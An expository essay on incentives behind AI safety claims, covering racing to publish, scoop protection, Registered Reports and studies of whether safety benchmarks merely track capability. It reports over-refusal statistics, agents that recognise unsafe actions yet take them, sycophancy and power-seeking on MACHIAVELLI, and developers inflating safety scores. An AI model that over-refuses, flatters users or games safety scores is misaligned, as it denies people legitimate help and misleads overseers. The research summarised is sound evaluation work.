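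Spence describes a related problem in which applicants can buy only one or three units of education. One unit is too cheap to deter less productive people from buying it, and three are too expensive for anyone. Small developers may face a similar gap between a free sentence in a model card and an audit that costs more than their whole project.

Wealth can also make the signal less informative about large companies. A careless company with an average cost of 14 still gains 6 by taking an independent test if it expects a reward of 20 from passing. The test still separates careful companies from careless ones if a public failure hurts a large company proportionately more, as it may if the company has customers to lose.

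A signal can be easy for careful developers to send and still be good, though, as long as it is difficult or risky for careless ones. A small team that has really run its tests can publish the prompts, the model's full answers, the scoring rules and the exact version tested with little extra work. A team with something to hide that publishes these details risks a stranger repeating the tests, and if the model is open-weight, that stranger doesn't need permission.

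Other developers may train on published prompts, so a team could instead give them to a trusted outsider, or publish them after the release and write new ones for the next model. Openness also deters faking only if someone checks, and the low number of downloads of Aurora-M's dataset suggests that small projects can't count on strangers to do so.

Funders or conferences could pay for some of that checking. If 100 small teams make safety claims, testing all of them at a fee of 4 each would cost 400, but testing 20 chosen at random would cost 80. If the test exposed every false claim it checked, a team making one would face a 20% chance of exposure, and a penalty of more than 45 would deter careless teams. If the test caught only half of the false claims it checked, that chance would fall to 10% and the penalty would have to exceed 90.

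Volunteers may have little to lose, so funders would probably have to test more teams or deny later grants to those that made false claims. Even then, careful teams would pay nothing for the test. As in Gujarat, a central fund would pay the testers, and developers couldn't choose who tested them.

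## Does racing to be first lower the quality of the work?

Repeated tests and careful review take time, and a team that expects a rival to publish first has a reason to cut them short. Scientists have long suspected that the priority rule encourages this. Charles Darwin complained that naming species after their discoverers put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

The suspicion that racing lowers quality is hard to test in most fields, because no measure separates how carefully a team worked from how interesting its topic was. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found an exception in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

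### How to grade a protein structure

A biologist usually starts by growing crystals of a protein, then fires X-rays at them and records the pattern of spots. The biologist then builds a model of where the atoms lie and adjusts it until it fits the data well enough. Spending longer on the crystals or the adjustments can produce a better structure. Scientists deposit finished structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

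Hill and Stein used three measures of quality from the archive:

- Resolution is the finest detail that the X-ray data show, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms, scientists can make out individual atoms. Above 4, the positions of individual atoms are meaningless.
- R-free measures how far the model departs from about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it. A perfect fit scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
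- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unrealistic angle, usually because of a mistake in the model.

The archive calculates or checks all three itself, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined them into one index. They also used the archive's dates to measure how long each team took from collecting its X-ray data to depositing its structure. This measure leaves out the time spent growing crystals, often the slowest step.

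Hill and Stein then estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used a statistical model to predict how the resulting paper would rank in citations over three years, based on facts that scientists could have known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. It explained only about 18% of the variation in papers' actual ranks, but that was enough to separate promising projects from unpromising ones on average.

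### Important proteins, poorer structures

The main comparison covers 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, each the first for its protein. The table compares projects at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. A race here means a second team had deposited the same or a very similar structure before the winner's became public.

| | Low potential (10th percentile) | Difference at high potential (90th percentile) |
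|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | About 6% | 3.8 percentage points higher, an increase of over 60% |
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | About 1.8 years | About two and a half months shorter |
| Quality index | Baseline | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If quality followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations would move a structure from the median to about the 24th percentile. A drop that size can matter for drug development. By one guideline, designing a drug around a protein requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or less. About 35% of these laboratories' structures missed the resolution threshold and 45% missed the R-free threshold, and fewer drugs targeted proteins whose best structure fell short.

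Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist to check whether the quality gap arose because careless scientists prefer more important proteins. The gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, so the same scientists did worse work on more important proteins. The difference in time also shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

### Competition or difficulty?

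Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Larger proteins are generally harder, but controlling for size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein therefore looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins without the same pressure to publish first.

Structural genomics groups provide a comparison because they receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later discoveries easier. They published papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories. If important proteins were simply harder to solve, the quality of the groups' work on them should have fallen by as much as it did in other laboratories.

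Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, quality fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and by more than 0.6 elsewhere. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about priority, in which case subtracting their decline would remove part of the effect.

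The groups were also faster, taking 0.6 years on average from data to deposit while other laboratories took 1.7, largely because the groups seldom wrote a paper to go with the structure. But they spent slightly longer on important proteins than on less important ones, while other laboratories spent less time on the important ones. A short project is therefore not necessarily careless. It depends on whether the scientists shorten the part of the work that improves quality.

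One result fits the explanation less well. Structures that ended up in a recorded race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than others, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein reply that a recorded race is a poor measure of the threat scientists felt, because many hurry to beat rivals who don't exist and others lose to rivals they never suspected. They instead used whether a protein came from humans, because these have more medical uses and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. That much extra competition went with projects about two months shorter and structures 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This method assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because they attract more competition. They found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

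### Asking scientists what they would do

Hill and Stein also varied the competition in an experiment, asking structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results and randomly changing its details. The 309 who completed the survey put the chance of having a rival at 57% if they expected to publish in a medium-impact journal and 72% if they expected to publish in a top one.

In a second scenario, respondents who read that a rival was very unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish, while those who read that one was almost certain expected to take 11. The second group also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but its score for planned checks was only 3.4% lower. These respondents apparently believed they could do nearly all the same checks in about two-thirds of the time. They may also have been reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would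 skip a check.

Hill and Stein extended the survey to other fields, and 8,237 of the nearly 100,000 researchers they contacted completed it. The results were similar in most fields, from ecology to optics, although the tendency of important projects to attract more rivals was strongest in structural biology. The survey did not include computer science.

### What the hurry cost

Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, judging by the best structure anyone eventually deposited for each protein. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and improving a structure usually meant growing new crystals and starting again.

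Hill and Stein estimate the cost of this repeated work at about $120,000 per structure. That comes to $2.3 billion for the 18,963 repeats that fully improved on the original, or $6.6 billion for all 54,816 repeats. Under other assumptions about the cost per structure, the total since the archive opened in 1971 ranges from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. By comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

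The upper figures probably overstate the waste, because they include repeats that improved nothing. A later team can also sometimes save money by starting from the first structure. The estimate also doesn't subtract the benefit of having a rough structure sooner. But it leaves out the cost of any delay to drug development, which could be large.

### A model of when to stop

A simplified version of Hill and Stein's model shows how the threat of a rival shortens a project. Suppose quality is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the time spent in units of six months. Quality then rises quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches 1, reaching 0.63 after six months and 0.86 after a year.

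A rival may publish at any moment, at a constant rate λ. The chance that the rival has not yet published by time *m* is e^(−λ*m*). If the first team to publish takes all the credit, a team that stops at time *m* can expect credit of

(1 − e^(−*m*)) × e^(−λ*m*)

Working a little longer raises quality at the rate e^(−*m*), but it also risks losing the credit for everything done so far, at the rate λ(1 − e^(−*m*)). The team should stop when these are equal, which happens at

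*m* = ln(1 + 1/λ), where quality is 1/(1 + λ)

| Rate λ | Average time until the rival publishes | Best time to stop | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 years | 14.4 months | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 2 years | 9.7 months | 0.80 |
| 1 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 weeks | 1.3 months | 0.20 |

The project's importance doesn't appear in the formula because doubling the credit for a result doubles it no matter when the team stops, so the best time to stop doesn't change. Importance lowers quality by attracting more rivals, which raises λ. In Hill and Stein's full model, the rivals also respond to each other, so if one team plans to finish sooner, the other hurries too.

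The rush eases if the runner-up gets some credit. Suppose a team that comes second receives a fraction *s* of what it would have received for coming first. When λ is 1 and *s* is less than a half, the best quality is

1 / (2(1 − *s*))

This gives 0.50 if the runner-up gets nothing, 0.67 if it gets 25% of the winner's credit, and 0.83 if it gets 40%. At 50% or more, the team never wants to stop. This is unrealistic, and it happens because the simplified model ignores every downside of delay except the rival.

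Hill and Stein's full model includes a general penalty for delay. In the mathematical appendix, they show that if first and second place earn equal credit, scientists take as long as they would without a rival. A funder who cared about the result but not about who produced it would choose the same length of time.

### Second place costs less than scientists fear

How hard scientists rush therefore depends on how much they think they will lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025) measured that loss in a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races to publish protein structures. Both teams had deposited their work before either knew the result, so the losing team could do little to revise it.

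Scooped papers, which a competitor beat to publication, received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winning papers, so the winners received 56% of the combined total. Scooped projects were also about six percentage points less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but most were still published.

Hill and Stein then asked structural biologists to imagine that a competitor had scooped their promising new project by publishing a paper in *Science*. The table's last column covers the races most like that scenario.

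| | Scientists' estimate | All races or projects | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing a scooped project | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine.

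The simplified model shows how much this mistake could matter. We can keep λ at 1 and assume that credit also loses about 10% of its value with every six months of delay, with or without a rival.

| Runner-up's credit as a share of the winner's | Best quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| 41%, as scientists expected | 0.72 |
| 79%, as Hill and Stein measured | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.91 |

With these invented rates, scientists who knew the real penalty would hardly rush, and most of the lost quality would come from overestimating the penalty. Hill and Stein suggest that better information might ease scientists' worries, but they did not test this.

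Some of the fear is reasonable, however. The citation penalty was close to zero when the second paper came out within a month of the first, but reached about 50% after eight months. Over the next five years, inexperienced scientists on losing teams also received 34% fewer citations to their later work than those on winning teams, and the gap for experienced scientists was 16%.

Being scooped may even lead teams to do more ambitious work. Teams scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams scooped later. They also tended to include more structures in their papers and write more about what the protein does.

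### Small samples as a winning strategy

Competition can lower quality even if no individual decides to cut corners. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists who differed in how much data they collected for each study. Larger samples gave more reliable results but took longer to collect, which gave competitors more time to publish first. New scientists tended to copy the most successful scientists.

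When the simulation rewarded priority, the population of scientists shifted towards smaller samples and less reliable research. Giving more credit to results published second reduced the harm. Increasing the resources needed to start each study also helped, because it penalised scientists who ran many small studies.

In the simulation, rewarding negative results, which reformers often recommend, made samples smaller. A small study is likely to miss a real effect, and scientists received the same reward for a negative result however weak the study was. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a commentary by one of the paper's authors, concludes that such rewards need to come with controls on quality.

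The commentary also quotes a reviewer who found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". The criticism is fair, since the simulation assumes that bigger samples take longer and that coming second pays less. The simulation can show that the argument is consistent and reveal surprises such as the one about negative results, but it can't show how large the effect is in a real field. Tiokhin and Derex tested the idea on people in a 2019 laboratory experiment, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, and found that competitors gathered less information.

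### Does this apply to AI safety?

Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in other fields where researchers agree on which projects are promising, coming second carries a real penalty, and quality depends more on steady effort than on lucky breakthroughs.

Red-teaming meets the last condition, because with another month a team can write more prompts, bring in outside raters and fix the faults it finds. The Aurora-M team could have added to its 40 test prompts or reviewed the responses it had only spot-checked. Nothing suggests that fear of a rival made the team stop where it did, and volunteers have other reasons to keep a project small. But waiting for the official guidance would have given another team four months to publish first.

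The other two conditions hold less well. Safety researchers disagree about which problems matter most, so they may not crowd into the same projects. A developer who loses one "first" can also add a qualifier and claim another, as the invented Heron team did, so losing matters less and there is less pressure to rush. The pressure is probably greatest for broad claims that a qualifier would spoil, such as being the first open model to comply with a major new law.

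Quality is also harder to see. Structural biologists hurried even though the archive would grade their work. Red-teaming has no equivalent automatic grade, so a developer may get much of the credit just for using the label. Suppose half of the credit depends on quality and the other half goes to whoever is first, however poor the work. In the simplified model, a team's expected credit becomes

(0.5 + 0.5(1 − e^(−*m*))) × e^(−λ*m*)

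The quality that is best for the team falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when λ is 0.25, and to zero when λ is 1, where the team does best by publishing immediately. Real reviewers would reject a paper with no work in it, but they may not notice that a test used 40 prompts when it needed 400. Better grading of safety work would therefore reduce the temptation to rush, as well as inform readers.

The harm from rushing also depends on whether others can build on the result. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If Sibley had rushed and covered only half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work. A rushed protein structure, however, usually has to be solved again from the beginning.

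A safety dataset is more like Sibley's survey, because other teams can add prompts or correct bad answers. The developers of a released model can publish an improved version, but people who have downloaded the first one can keep using it, so rushing a model release does more lasting harm than rushing a dataset or a paper.

### Preprints and arXiv's limit

Structural biologists usually wait two to six months between depositing a structure and seeing it published. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% said they rarely or never shared a preprint first. Machine-learning researchers can post a paper within days of finishing it.

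Fast posting can help or hurt quality. It shortens the anxious wait between finishing work and being able to prove when it was finished. It also lets a team post a rough version and improve it later, as the Aurora-M team did when it revised its paper. But rivals can post just as fast, so a team that waits for one more round of tests may find that a competitor has posted first. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that speeding up journals could reward lower-quality research, and the same reasoning applies to preprints.

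Studies of machine-learning papers give only indirect evidence on which effect is stronger. The rise in sensational wording at NeurIPS between 2015 and 2024 is consistent with fiercer competition for attention, but it doesn't show that the experiments got worse. To compare papers from crowded and quiet topics, as Hill and Stein did for proteins, researchers would need an independent score for how carefully each team ran its experiments.

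Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv, across all its fields, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as it explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

Submissions to a preprint server with an author cap rose again in October, by about 4% from September to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have grown faster without it. The total also doesn't measure whether the papers got better.

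The limit of two papers a month could help in the way that higher start-up costs did in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation, because it gives researchers a reason to combine several thin papers. But it does little to reduce racing, since someone with a single paper has as much reason as before to post it ahead of a rival. A group can also get around the limit by dividing its submissions among its members.

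### Journals that accept scooped papers

Some journals have tried to reduce the disadvantage of publishing second through policies known as scoop protection. In 2017 the life-sciences journal *eLife* said it would not penalise a paper because a similar one had come out a few weeks or months earlier. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal policy of considering papers that confirm or extend a recently published study.

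Hill and Stein's model and Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation predict better work when the runner-up gets more credit. *Scooped!* also provides evidence that journals are the right place to intervene, because most of the citation penalty for being scooped came from which journal accepted the paper. Among races in which both papers reached a ranked journal, the scooped paper received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal.

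The policy would make little difference unless the most prestigious journals took part. Scooped papers occasionally appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the competitor published. One publisher would share its data with Hill and Stein only on condition of anonymity, because it worried about public evidence that it published scooped papers.

None of this measures whether scientists slow down and do better work when they submit to journals with scoop protection. A researcher could compare the quality of structures published in *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* before and after their policies with structures in journals that made no change. Tiokhin cautioned, in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, that "scoop protection is no panacea".

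Machine-learning conferences could adopt a similar rule, although their emphasis on novelty would make that harder. The rule would be especially useful for safety tests. A second team that independently red-teams the same model may find faults that the first team missed, and if it finds none, readers have more reason to trust the first result. But conferences can't stop reporters and buyers from noticing only the first claim, so the rule would have less effect on claims made in model cards or press releases.

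### Accepting studies before the results

A Registered Report is a paper that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes, such as a larger sample. If the journal approves the plan, it agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, provided the researchers follow the plan.

Registered Reports weaken the motive to rush in two ways. The team already has a place to publish, so a competitor's paper is less of a threat, and reviewers can insist on adequate methods while there is still time to change them. Tiokhin and colleagues add that the extra work of writing a detailed plan before each study discourages researchers from running many weak ones. Their simulation also suggests that early review matters because Registered Reports reward negative results, which could encourage small studies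 if reviewers did not check the sample size first.

That case for Registered Reports is theoretical and doesn't show how much they would improve work in a fast-moving field. Tiokhin and Derex's experiment was a Registered Report, so the format can work for studies of competition, but one example can't show that it raises quality.

An AI safety team could register its test prompts, scoring rules and pass mark before testing a model. Had the Aurora-M team done this, reviewers might have asked it to use raters from outside the project and to train a comparison model without the safety data. The team also could not have picked a test that favored its model after seeing the answers.

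The main disadvantage of Registered Reports is delay. If reviewers need three months to approve a plan, the model may be out of date before the tests begin. The extra work is also hardest for small teams. The format is therefore better suited to tests that developers will reuse on many models than to one-off checks before a release.

### Paying people who don't need to be first

Another remedy is to fund some researchers whose jobs don't depend on priority. The best evidence for this comes from the structural genomics groups Hill and Stein studied, which did better work on important proteins than laboratories that had to compete. In a policy brief on the research, SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, argued that government subsidies for collaborative work can weaken the incentive to cut corners.

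The comparison is somewhat biased in the groups' favor. The groups tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins, and although Hill and Stein adjusted for size and potential, other differences may remain. The groups' scientists may also have had better equipment or more practice.

An AI safety funder could copy the arrangement by paying a permanent group to build and maintain test sets in many languages. It could judge the group by how many developers use the test sets and how few errors the test sets contain. The group could then take an extra month to check its prompts without worrying that another team would publish first.

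## Do the safety scores behind the claims measure safety?

Better grading of safety work helps only if the grades measure safety. A larger model usually knows more and reasons better, which may be enough to raise its score on a test of "truthfulness" or "ethics". Its developer can then present an ordinary improvement as safety work, and readers can't tell the difference from the score alone.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks have this weakness. For each benchmark, they calculated a capabilities correlation, which measures how closely models' ranking on the safety test follows their ranking on general ability.

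### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a set of models on several ability benchmarks, such as maths problems and exam questions. Put the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its ability score.
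4. Rank the models by ability score and again by safety score, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the orders match, −100% if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

In an invented example, five models take two ability benchmarks and a misuse test, which measures the percentage of harmful requests each model refuses.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Ability score | Truthfulness test | Misuse test |
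|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.0 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 0.0 | 50 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | 41 | 55 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 0.5 | 48 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 90 | 2.0 | 66 | 65 |

When two benchmarks rise together, the first principal component gives them equal weight, so the ability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores, divided by √2. Model C's maths score is average, so it rescales to 0. Its reading score is 10 points below average, which rescales to −0.71 because the standard deviation is about 14.1. Its ability score is −0.71/√2, or −0.5. The component explains 85% of the variation in the two columns.

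If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / *n*(*n*² − 1)

The truthfulness ranking matches the ability ranking except that Models B and D swap places, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For the misuse test, the sum is 22 and the correlation is −10%. A developer who replaced Model A with Model E could advertise a rise in truthfulness from 35 to 66 without having done any safety work, but would also have to explain the fall in the misuse score.

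### Which tests follow ability

Ren and colleagues used 12 ability benchmarks to analyse 27 base models and, separately, 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. All the models were open-weight. The first principal component of the benchmark scores explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a single number captured most of the differences in ability.

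As a reference point for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams. Their ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average among chat models. They treat anything below 40% as low. This threshold is reasonable for 26 models, because two unrelated rankings of that length would correlate beyond about ±39% only one time in twenty.

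The table gives results for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher score always means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models scored worse on safety.

| Area | Test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
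| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Moral behaviour | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 76.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square error | 20.1% |
| Misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Attempts to get around safeguards | Three HarmBench tests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
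| Knowledge useful for weapons and cyber-attacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks they examined, including tests of human preference, were highly correlated with model ability. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and on MT-Bench an AI model grades answers to 80 sets of questions. Many developers say such tests measure "alignment" with what people want, but people mostly want competent answers. The two tests' correlations with training compute were almost the same as those with ability, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

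Tests in the same area can give opposite results. More able models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. They did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether a model seeks power and does harm while playing text adventure games, and on the sycophancy test, which measures how often a model repeats the answer a user seems to want. Evidently, a model can recognise what is right and still not do it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks for AI systems that carry out tasks, describes the same pattern in several benchmarks, where agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

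The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy, so it rose almost in step with accuracy across models. Root-mean-square calibration error excludes accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%.

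*Safetywashing* shares several authors with MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and HarmBench, which all come out well by its method. Some of the same people also helped create ETHICS, which comes out badly, so the method doesn't simply favour their own work.

### What a larger model gains without safety work

A developer might announce the "first safety-tuned model" for some language or industry and support the claim with a higher safety score than an earlier model's. If the score comes from TruthfulQA, ETHICS or the BBQ questions with a clear answer, the new model may have scored higher because it is larger. Ren and colleagues gave the smallest Llama 2 chat model an ability score of −1.86 and the largest 1.21. A team that switched from the smallest to the largest could expect a higher TruthfulQA score before adding any safety examples.

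Larger models tended to do no better, or worse, on the tests of sycophancy and resistance to misuse, so size alone is a poor explanation for a higher score. A team that improves such a score while making its model more capable has probably done something specific to improve it.

WMDP has the reverse problem. It tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that would be useful to an attacker, and a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer questions correctly. Small models score well because they have little of this knowledge. The developer of a small open model could therefore advertise an excellent weapons-safety score that took no effort. The score would still be informative about risk, since a model without this knowledge can't give anyone much help, but it wouldn't show how careful the developer was.

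Developers of a capable model can also get a good WMDP score by training it to refuse. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Scoring this way may fairly measure what users can get from a closed model, but it could be misleading for an open-weight model, because tampering may remove the refusals and leave the knowledge.

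The simplest way to rule out the effect of model size is to compare versions of one model before and after safety tuning, as the Aurora-M team did. Ren and colleagues agree that this works, but they doubt that developers will keep to it. The BBQ paper presented its questions with a clear answer only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure for its open-weight Gemma models.

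### Models that refuse too much

A model can score well on a refusal test by refusing everything, so researchers have also written over-refusal tests, using harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to score worse on over-refusal tests. The average correlation between the two kinds of test was −42%. It was −51% among models released before October 2024 and −30% among later ones. This may mean that developers have become better at teaching models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the uncertainty in each half of the sample is large.

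A model that refuses slightly more harmful requests can also refuse many more harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests to a model are harmful. A cautious model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, while a more discerning model refuses 95% and 2%. The cautious model prevents four more harmful answers but refuses 792 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the four answers concern nerve agents, but it clearly isn't if they concern film piracy. A developer who publishes only the 99% figure hides how often the model refuses harmless requests.

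Aurora-M's CARP score avoids part of this problem, but it rewards helpfulness, so it can also rise with a model's ability. Publishing separate scores for refusal and over-refusal keeps the effects apart.

Over-refusal tests also give different results for the same model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, cite a finding that one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% depending on the test used. A developer could truthfully report either figure.

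### Is safety that comes with size still safety?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is better off with a true answer, whether the model gives it because of safety tuning or because the model is larger. If a property matters for safety and greater capability improves it, then capability has made the model safer in that respect. So it seems odd to call a test defective because capable models do well on it.

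Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They object to giving safety research the credit, and to spending scarce safety funding on problems that developers will solve anyway while making models more useful. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that accompanied the paper, advises safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability won't fix. It also warns against concluding that more capable models are safer overall, since the gains that make models more truthful also give them more knowledge that could help an attacker.

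The reply is convincing as a point about credit. Suppose a new model scores 62 on a truthfulness test and its predecessor scored 50. If other models of similar ability to the new one average 60, only two of the 12 points can plausibly be due to special effort. The developer can honestly advertise all 12 to users who want true answers, but a funder deciding whether to support the team's safety methods should look at those two points.

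Ren and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their argument, which is that a high correlation may mean only that the test fails to capture the property it is named after. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and a model can answer them all correctly and still deceive a user when it has a reason to. If funders stopped paying for honesty research because TruthfulQA scores were rising, they might abandon an unsolved problem.

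### A low correlation is not a mark of quality

Ren and colleagues say that a low capabilities correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A worthless test that graded answers by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero. MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, changed little from one model to another, so a developer could hardly use them to show improvement.

nostalgebraist commented on the post that a developer can exploit a test only if scores on it rise substantially with ability, and that a correlation between rankings doesn't show how large the rise is. adamk, who co-wrote the post, agreed that it would have been more natural to report the variation in scores between models alongside the correlation.

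### The result depends on the models

Another commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, shash42, argued that the correlations reflect the recent history of AI more than the tests themselves. More able models tend to be newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training. A safety score would then rise with ability even if ability contributed nothing to it. Someone who wanted a low correlation could also get one by choosing the right models.

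This can easily happen in a small sample. In the invented example, removing Model A changes the correlation between ability and the misuse test from −10% to 40%. Ren and colleagues had more models, but eight of their 26 chat models were different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5, so the sample was less varied than the number suggests.

Their own results also differ between base and chat models. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, it was −65.5% for base models and −18.2% for chat models, probably because many chat models had been safety-tuned. These differences support shash42's argument that training can change the relationship.

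adamk accepted that the correlations don't prove cause and may not hold for later models, and defended them as a practical starting point. The method works best, adamk added, when all the models have had the same kind of training. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, gives another reason for caution. It found almost no relationship between agents' refusal to complete harmful tasks and their ability to recognise harmless behaviour, but the result was unstable in small groups of models.

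Later work supports a weaker form of the main finding. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to ability tests than to other kinds of safety test. The average difference was only four percentage points, though it held for both older and newer models. Ren and colleagues' high figures for particular tests are therefore more reliable than any general claim that safety tests measure ability.

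### Tests with the same label can disagree

A safety score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to ability. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' rules against harmful use. They collected answers from 13 open models to each benchmark's prompts, then graded every answer with all five benchmarks' grading systems, each of which uses an AI model as the judge. The table shows how the five systems graded the answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

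| Grading system | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | about 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

ForbiddenQuestions' judge checks for any kind of answer, while JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. Both approaches are defensible, but depending on the judge, a developer could describe the same models as almost always unsafe or as safe nearly nine times in ten. Changing the grading system generally affected the results more than changing the prompts did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because they had so few models.

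The choice of grading system made little difference to the rankings of the best and worst models. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. Models in the middle moved much more, and one that its developers had adapted for finance shifted by nine places out of 13. A small team might announce an adapted open model like this as the first of its kind, and could probably find a grading system that ranked it well.

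Desai and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Different tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, usually ranked models similarly, but different tests of refusal or of bias often did not. The average correlation between tests of the same property was 29 percentage points lower for safety than for ability, and the gap was wider among newer models. Two tests resembled each other more if both used an AI judge than if both were meant to measure the same property. They caution that the tests aren't necessarily bad, since "bias" may cover several things that don't rise and fall together.

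Even a single test can combine unrelated behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HarmBench, whose 400 or so prompts include 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and copyright, predicted the models' answers clearly better than one number did. One number should predict them well if refusing harmful requests were a single general tendency. A model that went from refusing none of the copyright requests to refusing all of them would gain about 25 points, even if its answers about chemical weapons did not change.

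Stewart and colleagues wanted to study three other refusal tests in the same suite, but models already passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. A high score on any of these three tests therefore hardly distinguishes a new model from its rivals.

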